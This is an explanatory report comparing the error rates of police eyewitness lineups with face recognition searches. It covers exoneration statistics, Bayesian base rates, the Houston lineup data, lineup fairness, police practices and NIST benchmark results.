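# Comparing AI Error with the Flawed Human Procedure It Would Replace: Face Recognition and Eyewitness Identification

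## What are the two procedures, and what counts as an error?

Police use eyewitness identification and face recognition to identify an unknown person they want to find. In eyewitness identification, someone who saw the crime picks that person out from memory, usually from a set of photographs. In a face recognition search, software compares an image of the unknown person, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones.

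Both procedures have put innocent people in jail. Post-conviction DNA tests have cleared more than 375 people in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had helped convict about 70% of them, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a handbook for judges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented US wrongful arrests tied to false face recognition matches as of March 2026. These totals are little help in judging which procedure is safer, because the DNA cases are convictions, the software cases are arrests, and nobody knows how often US police show witnesses a lineup.

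Suppose a test shows that the software sometimes names the wrong person. If a regulator banned police from using it, they would go on asking witnesses, who also name the wrong person. The software's error rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the human baseline, which is the error rate of the human procedure that police would otherwise use.

Some people conclude that police should have the software wherever it errs less than people do. Others say this is the wrong test, whatever the error rates are. In *Man vs. Machine*, a law student's note, Bowen (2022) finds the idea of replacing witnesses with software tempting but argues that in some cases the software does no better than the witness.

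### A photo lineup, step by step

A lineup starts with a suspect the police already have in mind, perhaps from a tip or, these days, a face recognition search. An officer combines a photograph of the suspect with photographs of five fillers, people the police know to be innocent, from an existing database. Six photographs is the American standard, while British police commonly use nine. The National Academies guide advises choosing fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit rather than fillers who resemble the suspect, because the description comes directly from the witness's memory.

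The officer then shows the photographs, either all at once in a "six-pack" or one after another. Ideally this officer does not know which photograph is the suspect's and so cannot reveal it by a glance or a pause. Standard instructions normally include a warning that the culprit may not be among the photographs. The witness picks a face or nobody and says how confident they are. The officer records that statement immediately, preferably on video.

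Several of these steps went wrong in the case of Uriah Courtney, whom a US court sentenced to life for a sexual assault. The victim and a passer-by had told police that the attacker was white, about 25 and brown-haired, and wore a goatee. Three of the five fillers had no facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was more noticeable than the other two men's facial hair. For a witness looking for a beard, the six-person lineup was closer to a three-person one. The officer running it knew which man was the suspect. The victim called Courtney's photograph "most similar", said she was "not sure" and put her confidence at 60%, but by the trial she was certain. Courtney served eight years before DNA testing excluded him.

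### A face recognition search, step by step

A search starts with a picture called the probe image. The software finds the face, straightens and crops it, and shrinks the result, sometimes to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network then turns the picture into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person so that two pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people do not.

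The software has already made a template for every face in the gallery, the database of known people. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and produces similarity scores. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns that a score is neither a probability nor a "percentage match", because each developer uses its own scale. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Some scales run from 0 to 1, and one runs to 19,000.

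The next step depends on the threshold, the score below which the software reports no match. NIST (2021), the US standards agency that tests these products, calls a search "identification" if the threshold is above zero and "investigation" if it is zero.

Live face recognition cameras in the street compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers when a match scores above a set threshold. The officers then decide whether to stop the person. In 2026, London's police set the threshold at 0.64 and used a watchlist of roughly 18,000 faces.

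Detectives investigating a past crime usually search without a threshold. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces, even if the person in the probe is not in the gallery. A human reviewer then picks a candidate from the list or rejects them all. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the case of Robert Williams, whom Michigan police wrongly arrested for theft, the list had 243 images and the examiner chose the ninth. A candidate the reviewer picks becomes a lead and may then appear as the suspect in a photo lineup.

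### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when the procedure points to an innocent person as the one sought, and a false negative occurs when the right person is present but the procedure misses them. In practice, these errors take different forms in a lineup and in the two kinds of search.

| | Photo lineup | Search with a threshold | Search with a candidate list |
|---|---|---|---|
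| **False positive** | The witness picks the suspect, and the suspect is innocent | The software returns somebody other than the person in the probe | The reviewer picks a candidate who is not the person in the probe |
| **False negative** | The suspect is the culprit, and the witness picks a filler or nobody | The person is in the gallery but scores below the threshold | The person is in the gallery but missing from the list, or the reviewer passes over them |

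The table leaves out one kind of mistake, choosing a filler from a culprit-absent lineup (one whose suspect is innocent). A witness who does this is wrong about the filler but, as *Too good to be true* (2016) points out, has correctly rejected the suspect. Police know that the filler is innocent, so nobody goes to jail. It makes sense to keep "false positive" for the choice of an innocent suspect and to count filler choices separately.

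Filler choices are still worth counting because they help police spot bad witnesses. A witness who guesses among six photographs in a fair lineup picks the suspect one time in six and a filler five times in six, as *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* explains. So for every innocent suspect picked by guessing witnesses, police should see about five choices they know to be wrong. A face recognition candidate list includes no one already known to be innocent, so a reviewer's mistake looks the same as a correct choice.

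The reviewer also has a much larger role than "human check" suggests. With the threshold at zero, the software's own false positive rate is 100%, because every search for a person who is not in the gallery still returns a list. The reviewer has to do all the rejecting. The National Academies report on the software gives the example of a reviewer who wrongly accepts only 1% of non-matching faces. If that reviewer looks at 50 of them, the chance of making at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the 50 judgements are independent. The 1% rate may also be too low, since the software picked those 50 faces for their likeness to the probe.

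Setting a threshold shortens the list and gives the reviewer fewer chances to make a mistake, but it also loses true matches that score low, as those from blurred or old photographs tend to. Lineups have a similar trade-off, because instructions that make witnesses less willing to choose should spare some innocent suspects but also let some guilty ones go.

### Errors out of how many?

Published error rates for these procedures use very different denominators. On 9 April 2026, London's police ran live cameras on Harlesden High Street. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 5,998 faces seen, nine alerts and one false alert, and gives the false alert rate as 0.016%, or one error per 5,998 faces. Per alert, the rate was one in nine, or 11%. The first rate is relevant to a shopper wondering how likely a wrongful stop is, and the second to an officer deciding how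 far to trust an alert.

Harlesden was a bad day, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic; most days in the record had no confirmed false alert. Over a whole year, the error rate still depends heavily on the denominator. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, so about 0.5% were false. It also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which is the share of all scanned faces that triggered a false alert. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* puts the number of faces scanned at more than three million. The two rates describe the same ten errors but differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

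A trial by the British Transport Police at London stations is an extreme case. By June 2026 its cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The group campaigns against the technology, but *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the count was still one false match after the trial had passed 500,000 faces. The June count gives a very low rate of false alerts per face scanned, less than 1 in 330,000, but a rate of 100% per alert.

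When software searches a stored database, its error rate can also be calculated per comparison or per search. NIST defines the false positive identification rate as false positives divided by searches, and shows that it roughly equals the number of faces in the gallery multiplied by the false match rate of one comparison. Suppose software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100 million. In a gallery of one million faces, about one in 100 searches for a person who is not there will still return a match. With ten million faces, it is about one in ten. This approximation assumes the same false match rate for every demographic group, which real software seldom achieves. A vendor can honestly quote the per-comparison rate, and a police chief can easily mistake it for the risk of a false match in a search.

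The error rate for lineups can be a share of all lineups held or of all identifications made. Researchers who stage a crime know who is guilty, and they usually report the share of culprit-absent lineups in which witnesses pick an innocent suspect. In court, a witness has already picked the defendant, so the court needs to know how often such identifications are correct.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

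Getting from the researcher's number to the court's takes Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In words, the probability that an identified suspect is guilty equals the guilty suspects whom witnesses identify, divided by all the suspects, guilty or innocent, whom witnesses identify. This probability is suspect-identification accuracy. Write *b* for the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is in fact the culprit; *h* for the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect; and *f* for the chance that a witness picks an innocent one. Then:

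$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{identified}) = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Each row below describes 1,000 hypothetical lineups in which witnesses pick the suspect 50% of the time when the suspect is guilty (*h*) and 10% of the time when the suspect is innocent (*f*). These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and only the base rate changes between rows.

| Base rate | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Suspect-identification accuracy |
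|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 35% | 175 | 65 | 73% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |

So the same witness, picking out a photograph with the same confidence, is almost certainly right in one police district and probably wrong in another. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* makes a similar point, that even a confident identification deserves scepticism where the suspect is almost never guilty, and a hesitant one is strong evidence where the suspect almost always is.

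Laboratory studies typically put the culprit in half of their lineups. Real police do not know what share of their lineups contain the culprit, which is called the base rate. According to *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, the only field estimate comes from Houston and is 35%. Researchers inferred it by fitting a statistical model to witnesses' choices, without independent knowledge of who was guilty, so the true figure could be quite different. The base rate depends on how much evidence police gather before they put somebody in a lineup, so a force that requires only a hunch will have a low one.

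These Bayesian measures depend on more than the base rate. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* criticizes discussions of them for neglecting how well witnesses can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, which in the formula is the difference between *h* and *f*. If *h* and *f* are equal, the fraction reduces to *b*, and the identification gives the court no new information.

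The same arithmetic applies to software. For a live camera, the base rate is the tiny share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Suppose one passer-by in 100,000 is on the list, and the software always catches them but also wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else. About half of its alerts will be false. If nobody on the list walks past, every alert will be false, however accurate the software is. That may have happened at the London stations, but the count would have been the same if wanted people had walked past and the software had missed them.

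### Memory and matching

Even with matching denominators, the witness and the software do different jobs. A legal definition quoted in the National Academies guide describes the eyewitness as testifying "from memory", and Bowen calls the whole procedure a test of memory. The witness compares a photograph with the memory of a face seen once, often briefly and in fear. That memory fades with time, and the witness's confidence can grow without the memory improving, as it did in Courtney's case.

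Face recognition software compares two pictures, and so does an officer who checks a suspect's photograph against a still from a camera. Psychologists call the human version unfamiliar face matching. It requires no memorising, and another examiner can repeat it a year later with the same two images, but nobody can repeat a witness's first look at a lineup.

The weak point of matching is the probe image. A witness may have seen the culprit from a metre away in daylight when the only camera was across the road. Police in the United States arrested Christopher Gatlin after a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. A person checking the software's answer has to rely on the same picture. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that a human check is enough, partly because the software is often more accurate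 than the person and tends to err on hard cases.

The human baseline therefore varies by case. Face recognition software needs an image to search with, so it cannot replace a witness when no camera recorded the crime. When a camera recorded the culprit but no witness saw the face, the alternative to the software is an officer comparing photographs by eye, or an unsolved case. Software and eyewitness identification are direct alternatives only when police have both a usable image and a witness who saw the culprit's face.

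## How often do eyewitnesses identify the wrong person?

Nobody knows the exact rate, because police seldom learn for certain whether the person a witness picked was guilty. For well-run lineups, the evidence suggests that roughly 10% to 20% of the suspects witnesses identify are innocent. The figure is closer to 5% when the witness is immediately certain. The rate could be much higher when police run the lineup badly.

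### Exonerations

The most commonly quoted figure is that mistaken eyewitnesses helped to convict the defendant in 70% of US DNA exonerations. The Innocence Project, a legal organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, describes 364 of these exonerations in *DNA Exonerations in the United States*. The prisoners had served 14 years on average. In 32% of the misidentification cases, the same innocent person was misidentified more than once, so agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence than it looks.

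The share is much lower among all exonerations than among DNA exonerations. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* attributes 38 of that year's exonerations, or 26%, at least partly to a mistaken witness. Part of the gap probably comes from the crimes involved. DNA cases make up only about 15% of US exonerations and tend to be sexual assaults and murders, according to the Innocence Project's *Research Resources*. Drug convictions seldom depend on a witness picking out a stranger. In the exonerations that UNLV's *Criminal Exonerations* (2024) covers, murder fell from 52% of cases before 2000 to 22% afterwards, while drug and other offences rose from 4% to 33%. A shift like that would lower the share of cases with a mistaken witness even if witnesses had not improved.

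The 70% and 26% figures are shares of people already known to be innocent, so neither is an error rate, which would be the share of all identifications that were wrong. Seventy per cent of 375 people is about 260. Dividing 260 by the number of identifications US police obtained over the same decades would give the rate of *known* errors, but nobody counted the identifications. The rate would be 0.26% if there were 100,000 and 0.026% if there were a million.

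Even a correct count of exonerations would understate the number of mistaken identifications, because most never come to light this way. A DNA test can clear a prisoner only if the culprit left biological material, somebody kept it and a lawyer got it tested. An armed robber who takes a wallet and runs usually leaves nothing to test. Exonerations prove that mistaken identifications can survive a trial, and they help researchers see how the mistakes happen, but researchers cannot use them to work out how common the mistakes are.

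### Filler choices in real lineups

Real lineups are a better basis for calculating an error rate, because a witness who picks a filler, someone known to be innocent, has certainly made a mistake. Wells, Kovera, Douglass and colleagues (2020), in *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, compared field studies covering 6,734 police lineups with laboratory experiments. Witnesses picked a filler in 23.7% of the real lineups and 27.9% of the laboratory ones.

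Real witnesses pick known innocents, called fillers, from lineups nearly as often as laboratory volunteers do, even though volunteers know that nobody will go to prison if they guess and might guess more freely. This does not prove that the two groups are equally accurate, because filler choices also depend on how often the culprit is in the lineup, which experimenters control and police do not know.

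*Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* (Steblay and Wells, 2020) reports that witnesses do not identify the suspect in about 60% of real lineups. Out of 100 lineups, witnesses pick the suspect in about 40, a filler in about 24 and nobody in about 36.

Witnesses picked a filler in 24% of all lineups, but in about 37% (24 out of 64) of the lineups where they picked someone. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* quotes a field study of 1,039 lineups in which about 40% of identifications were of fillers. That is not evidence that its witnesses were worse than those behind the 24% figure, because the 40% also leaves out lineups where the witness picked nobody.

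Filler choices don't include the mistake that matters most, picking an innocent suspect, because police can't tell it from a correct identification. But they can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how often it happens. In a fair lineup, mistaken witnesses should choose about one innocent suspect for every five fillers. If all 24 filler choices came from lineups without the culprit, about five of the 40 suspects identified would be innocent, or 12%. The true figure should be lower, since some witnesses pick a filler when the culprit is present.

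This ceiling holds only if the lineups are fair. If they all resembled the one that helped convict Uriah Courtney, in which only about three of the six faces were plausible, fillers would receive two of every three mistaken choices instead of five of every six. With the same 24 filler choices, up to 12 of the 40 suspects, or 30%, could then be innocent.

The records have gaps too. Steblay and Wells found only 11 published field studies that counted the decisions of real witnesses to serious crimes. They also point out that officers who know which photograph is the suspect's often leave a witness's choice of a filler out of the file. In a 2013 survey of US police, 37% of agencies said they wrote a lineup report only if the witness identified the suspect. Researchers who work from old case files will therefore tend to undercount filler choices, which would make identifications of innocent suspects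 look rarer than they are.

### What Houston's lineups suggest

A more precise estimate needs a record of how confident each witness was, and one exists for Houston. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, by the psychologists John Wixted and Laura Mickes, reexamines 348 photo lineups that Houston police showed to robbery witnesses. The officers running the lineups did not know who the suspect was, and the fillers fitted the witness's description. Immediately after picking someone, witnesses rated their choice as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative".

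The table below shows their choices. The last column assumes that one innocent suspect was chosen for every five fillers, so its figures are an upper limit only if the lineups were fair.

| Witness's confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Innocent suspects implied, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71 | 17 | 3 (5% of 71) |
| Strong tentative | 28 | 33 | 7 (24% of 28) |
| Weak tentative | 15 | 54 | 11 (72% of 15) |
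| All identifications | 114 | 104 | 21 (18% of 114) |

The other 130 witnesses picked nobody. By this simple calculation, a suspect whom a witness picked confidently was very probably guilty, while a tentative pick was little better than a guess.

Wixted and Mickes go further with signal detection theory, a standard way to model decisions that depend on noisy evidence. In their model, each face produces a memory signal, a number for how strongly it matches the witness's memory of the culprit. Signals vary from face to face in a bell curve:

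$$\text{innocent face} \sim N(0,\,1) \qquad\qquad \text{guilty suspect} \sim N(d',\,1)$$

Fillers and innocent suspects share the first curve, which has an average of 0. Guilty suspects have a higher average, *d*′, which measures how well witnesses can tell the guilty from the innocent. The witness considers only the face with the strongest signal and picks it if that signal passes a minimum level. If the signal also passes a second or third level, the witness is more confident.

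In the model that best fitted the Houston data, the three levels were 1.27, 1.73 and 2.28. The value of *d*′ was 2.93 when witnesses saw all the photographs together and 2.03 when they saw them one at a time. With these values, an innocent face passes the top level about 1% of the time. A guilty suspect's face passes it about 74% of the time when witnesses see the photographs together and 40% when they see them one at a time.

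The fillers also let the model estimate the base rate without data on whether any particular suspect was guilty. If every suspect were innocent, suspects would get about a sixth of the choices at every level of confidence. In Houston they got 22% of the weak tentative choices, close to a sixth, but 81% of the positive ones. The model also uses the number of witnesses who picked nobody. A base rate of 35% fits the whole pattern best, which means that 65% of the lineups held an innocent suspect. A base rate of 50% fits significantly worse.

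The 65% estimate implies that about 226 lineups had an innocent suspect, but in most of them the witness picked a filler or nobody, so it does not mean that 65% of the people Houston police charged were innocent. Wixted and Mickes estimate that positive identifications would be about 97% correct if half the suspects were guilty. Applying Bayes' rule with Houston's estimated base rate of guilty suspects lowers this to about 95%, which agrees with the ceiling in the table.

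In *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, Cohen and colleagues tested whether the method could recover the true share of guilty suspects from 10,137 decisions in 13 experiments, without being told which suspects were guilty. It could when the lineups were fair and witnesses varied in confidence, but it failed when the fillers were a poor match for the suspect. It also underestimated the share of guilty suspects when the witness had seen a weapon. Most of the Houston robberies involved a weapon, so the 65% estimate for innocent suspects may be too high. That estimate also comes from one city and one type of crime. It is still good evidence that police put many innocent people in lineups, but the exact share is uncertain.

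### Confidence and viewing distance

Researchers can check the Houston estimates with laboratory experiments, in which they know who is guilty. Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025) ran one online with 6,230 participants, using lineup procedures much like Houston's and simulating five viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet. Wixted and Mickes reanalysed the results.

Of the 2,720 participants who saw a lineup without the culprit, 41% picked someone. No one in these lineups was designated as the suspect, so Wixted and Mickes count one in six of those picks as an identification of an innocent suspect. An innocent suspect's risk of being identified is therefore about 7% per lineup. When the culprit was present, participants picked the culprit 59% of the time. From these two rates, Bayes' rule gives a 90% chance that an identified suspect is guilty if half of all suspects are guilty, and an 82% chance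 if 35% are, as in Houston. At 35%, then, 18% of identified suspects are innocent, the same as the Houston ceiling.

High-confidence identifications were again about 97% correct, and as distance increased, their accuracy dropped noticeably only at 210 feet, to 89%. The share of participants who identified a suspect with high confidence fell much more, from 33% at 10 feet to fewer than 3% at 210 feet. Wixted and Mickes conclude that witnesses who had a poor view generally know it and require a stronger match before they say they are sure.

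Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) showed 3,762 participants a culprit at a simulated distance of 3, 10 or 20 metres. Confident identifications were about 97% correct at 3 metres but only 63% correct at 20 metres, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Wixted and Mickes reply that the 63% rests on very few people. Only 19 of the 1,194 participants in the 20-metre group identified a suspect with high confidence, and a few who were not taking the task seriously could have lowered the figure. The figure is indeed uncertain, since 19 identifications are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 80%. But nearly all of that range would be a problem for a court. Participants in this group could barely tell guilty faces from innocent ones (*d*′ was 0.29), so confidence may stop being a useful guide to accuracy when the view is this poor. Real witnesses with such a poor view may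 also tell the police that they could not identify anyone, in which case few of them would see a lineup.

Giacona and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect among the real Houston witnesses. They compared witnesses who had a good view with those who had two or more handicaps, such as bad light or a brief glimpse. When witnesses chose someone with high confidence, they chose the suspect 87% of the time if their view was good and 71% if it was poor. The researchers concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate.

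The disagreement is again partly about which denominator to use. Their measure counts every filler choice against the witness, but nobody goes to jail when a witness picks a filler. In the Ayala experiment, the same measure was 88% for shorter distances and 73% for longer ones. Because the experiment recorded who was guilty, Wixted and Mickes could also calculate that 98% and 96% of the identified suspects, respectively, were guilty. So when witnesses have a poor view, police lose some useful identifications and witnesses choose fillers much more often, but in a fair lineup most of these mistakes fall on fillers rather than the suspect.

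### Were the lineups fair?

These reassuring numbers all assume fair lineups, and Steblay and Wells doubt that police usually build them. To test lineups, they gave a witness's description of the culprit to people who had not seen the crime, showed them the lineup and asked them to guess who the suspect was. In a fair six-person lineup, these "mock witnesses" should pick the suspect about one time in six.

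Steblay and Wells collected results from five studies covering 365 lineups in eight US cities. In 41% of the lineups, mock witnesses picked the suspect significantly more often than chance. Chicago had the highest figure, 68%. Police there used live lineups and sometimes noted that they could not find suitable fillers. This happened even though police in all five studies knew that researchers were collecting the lineups, and many had training in how to build them.

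In Houston, one of the cities, the share of mock witnesses who picked out the suspect ranged from 2% to 92% across the 60 lineups in this analysis. If Houston's lineups had effectively contained only three plausible faces, the 17 confident filler choices would mean that up to nine of the 71 suspects could be innocent, or 12% instead of 5%.

Wixted and Mickes answer that they had based their estimates on the fair lineups. In that set, 48 mock witnesses picked the suspect, on average, no more often than chance. Wixted and his colleagues had moved a more biased set to the supplementary material. Steblay and Wells had already objected to averaging across lineups in this way. If half of a city's lineups are biased towards the suspect and half are biased away, the average looks fair even though no single lineup is. In Steblay and Wells's own data, bias towards the suspect was about twice as common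 as bias away.

Fitzgerald, Tredoux and Juncu (2023) add that a lineup can look fair and still be biased. A witness might have seen the suspect's photograph on social media before the lineup, or police might have chosen the suspect for resembling a published image. Mock witnesses, who have only the description, would not notice either problem.

Wixted and Mickes therefore changed the model so that innocent suspects could produce stronger memory signals than fillers. The new model first detected the bias in 200,000 simulated decisions from biased lineups. When they then fitted it to the Houston data, they found no bias, and the estimated base rate stayed at 35%. Forcing a small bias into the model made the fit worse.

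This is a good answer to the claim that Houston's lineups were biased in general, but a weaker answer to the point about averages. In the new model, every innocent suspect has the same average advantage, so the estimated advantage could be near zero even if some lineups were biased towards the suspect and others away. The lineups biased towards an innocent suspect would still produce some confident mistakes. With only 348 lineups, it is also hard to rule out a modest bias.

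The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Gary Wells, who wrote the critique with Steblay, has also written with Wixted. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes their joint conclusion that confidence is a reliable guide to accuracy under "pristine" conditions. Wixted and Mickes also accept that a confident witness can be unreliable if something contaminated the witness's memory before the lineup. The two sides still disagree about how many real lineups are good enough for the 97% figure to apply.

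### Police practices that change the error

Police control almost everything about a lineup, unlike the lighting at the crime scene. One important protection is blind administration, in which the officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, recommends it and offers two substitutes for departments that cannot spare a second officer. A computer can present the photographs, or the officer can put them in folders and shuffle them. Blind administration should also produce better records, since an officer who does not know who the suspect is has less reason to omit a witness's choice of someone else.

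Fair fillers matter because a mistaken witness may pick one of them instead of an innocent suspect. Warning witnesses that the culprit may not be present lets them know they can pick nobody.

Police also need to record the witness's confidence as soon as the witness makes an identification. The National Research Council found that confidence at trial is not a reliable guide to accuracy, partly because praise from an officer or news about the case can make a witness more confident. Jennifer Thompson, who was raped by a stranger in 1984, hesitated for several minutes between two photographs before choosing Ronald Cotton's, and she was not certain. By the trial she was highly confident. Cotton served more than ten years before DNA identified another man.

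The last rule is to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. A witness who has seen the suspect's photograph in one lineup may recognise the photograph, rather than the culprit, in the next. The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness’s Memory of a Suspect Only Once* describes the case of a man named Flores, whom a court sent to death row largely because a witness confidently identified him at trial. She had failed to pick him from the first lineup, which Wixted and his colleagues argue was evidence of his innocence.

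Evidence on how many police forces follow these rules comes from *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025), in which 187 US agencies answered questions about their photo lineups.

| Practice in photo lineups | Share of agencies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Have a written policy | 92% |
| Train officers to use fillers who fit the description | 96% |
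| Warn that the culprit may not be present | 86% |
| Ask how confident the witness is | 84% |
| Forbid officers to give the witness feedback | 63% |
| Require a video recording | 48% |
| Ask whether the witness has already seen a photograph of the suspect | 43% |
| Keep detective, administrator and prosecutor from knowing which photograph is the suspect's | 13% |

Written policies have spread quickly. In the previous national survey, published in 2013 by the Police Executive Research Forum, a research organisation, 64% of agencies had no written policy for photo lineups. Blind administration is far less common, although the 13% figure understates the protection witnesses get. In answer to a separate question, 79% of agencies said they tell the officer not to sit where the witness's screen or photographs are visible, which achieves some of the same effect. That group may include some or all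 of the 13%.

These answers probably make police practice look better than it is. Only 22% of the agencies contacted replied, and those that take lineups seriously may have been more likely to reply. Some questions received fewer than 90 answers. Agencies were also describing their rules rather than their actual lineups, and the Steblay and Wells results show that a force can train its officers to choose good fillers and still produce biased lineups.

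State laws are changing in the same direction, but unevenly. Half of US states had adopted the core reforms by 2020, according to the Evidence-Based Professionals Society's *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Indiana passed its first eyewitness identification law only in 2025, according to the Innocence Project's *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*.

Showing witnesses photographs one at a time is a popular reform that may not have helped. Researchers recommended it to police in the 1990s and 2000s so that witnesses would not just choose the closest match in the group, and Amendola and colleagues found that 61% of agencies now use only this method. Yet witnesses in both Houston and the Ayala experiment were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when they saw the photographs together. Showing them one at a time may still have an advantage, since Steblay and Wells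 found that biased lineups seemed to do less harm that way. The National Research Council considered the question unresolved in 2014, but newer results lean towards showing the photographs together, provided that the fillers are good.

The choice of procedure may matter more than any of these details. In the survey, 64% of agencies use showups, in which the witness sees only one person, often someone officers have just stopped in the street. Two-thirds of the agencies that answered a question about handcuffs allow the person to be wearing them. A showup has no fillers, so any mistaken identification falls on an innocent suspect and can't be recognized as a mistake from the choice alone. Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of high-confidence identifications at about 80% for a highly suggestive showup, against about 95% for a well-run lineup. Where a lineup is practical, a police force that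 replaced such showups with well-run lineups could therefore cut the errors of its most confident witnesses from about one in five to one in twenty without buying any software.

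## How accurate is face recognition in tests and in police work?

On clear, front-facing photographs, the best face recognition software almost never misses the right person, even in a database of 12 million people. Police searches are harder, and nobody knows how often they lead officers to pursue an innocent person. The best figures from police work come from live street cameras, where about one alert in 200 was false in London and one in 32 in Western Australia. Those cameras look for people the police have already named, whereas an eyewitness is asked to identify who committed a crime.

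### How NIST tests a search

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the usual benchmark. Developers send it their software as a sealed program, and NIST tests the software on photographs that the developers have never had for training. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes six collections of these photographs: front-view mugshots, side-view mugshots, webcam pictures, visa-style portraits, pictures from immigration lanes and pictures from self-service kiosks. None of the six consists of security camera footage from crimes.

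The programs tested are prototypes from the developers' research laboratories, so a police force may be using an older or faster program that is less accurate. One of NEC's versions missed twenty times as many people as another, in exchange for processing photographs faster.

NIST first builds a gallery, for example one mugshot of each of 12 million people. It then searches for some people who are in the gallery and counts how often the software fails to return them. It also searches for people who are not in the gallery and counts how often the software returns somebody anyway. For a threshold *T*, these counts give two error rates:

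$$\text{false negative identification rate} = \frac{\text{searches that do not return the right person with a score of at least } T}{\text{searches for people who are in the gallery}}$$

$$\text{false positive identification rate} = \frac{\text{searches that return anybody with a score of at least } T}{\text{searches for people who are not in the gallery}}$$

If the software finds 995 of 1,000 people who are in the gallery, its false negative rate, or miss rate, is 0.5%. If it returns a stranger in three of 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, its false positive rate is 0.3%. A search counts as one false positive whether it returns one stranger or twenty.

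According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the owner of a system usually sets its threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate. That suits a boarding gate, where nobody has time to check each result.

Detectives usually search without a threshold, so the software returns candidates even when the right person is not in the database, and the false positive rate is 100%. For this "investigative" use, NIST therefore reports only the miss rate, usually as the share of searches in which the right person is in the database but not at the top of the list. A 0.1% error rate on the investigative test doesn't measure what a product does when the culprit is not in the database.

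### The best scores on NIST's photographs

Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page, reproduces NIST's results from March 2023, by which time 93 developers had submitted 341 algorithms. The table gives the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved. In the "threshold" column, the software was limited to returning a stranger in at most 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery.

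| Photographs | People or images in the gallery | Missed, with a threshold | Missed, no threshold (right person not on top) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshots taken at least 12 years apart | 3 million | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| Webcam pictures against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Border pictures taken at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 0.45% |
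| Kiosk pictures against visa portraits | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Side views against front-view mugshots | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |

In one row, the search with a threshold missed slightly fewer people, probably because it counts as a success if the right person appears anywhere in the list, while the other column requires that person to be ranked first.

With good mugshots, the best software failed about one time in 1,000. With kiosk pictures, it failed nearly 50 times as often. The kiosk camera sits above a touchscreen, so people usually look down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees. Tall people's faces are sometimes cut off at the eyes or mouth, and ceiling lights leave some faces dark. The kiosk pictures are the closest of NIST's collections to footage from a shop's security camera, though the person is still standing within arm's reach.

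The products also perform very differently on the hard photographs. Neurotechnology ranked in the top 4% on mugshots, but with a threshold it missed 24% of the people in the kiosk pictures, five times the best developer's rate. A police force that buys software based on its mugshot ranking could easily get a product that does badly on the pictures its detectives have.

These scores have probably improved since 2023, mostly on the harder pictures. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a presentation by ROC, another vendor, compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones, using NIST results as of April 2025. Mugshot accuracy had barely changed, but errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on border pictures and 1.3 on kiosk pictures. Those results are for comparing two photographs rather than searching a gallery, but a similar gain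 in searches would bring the 4.8% kiosk figure down to about 3.7%.

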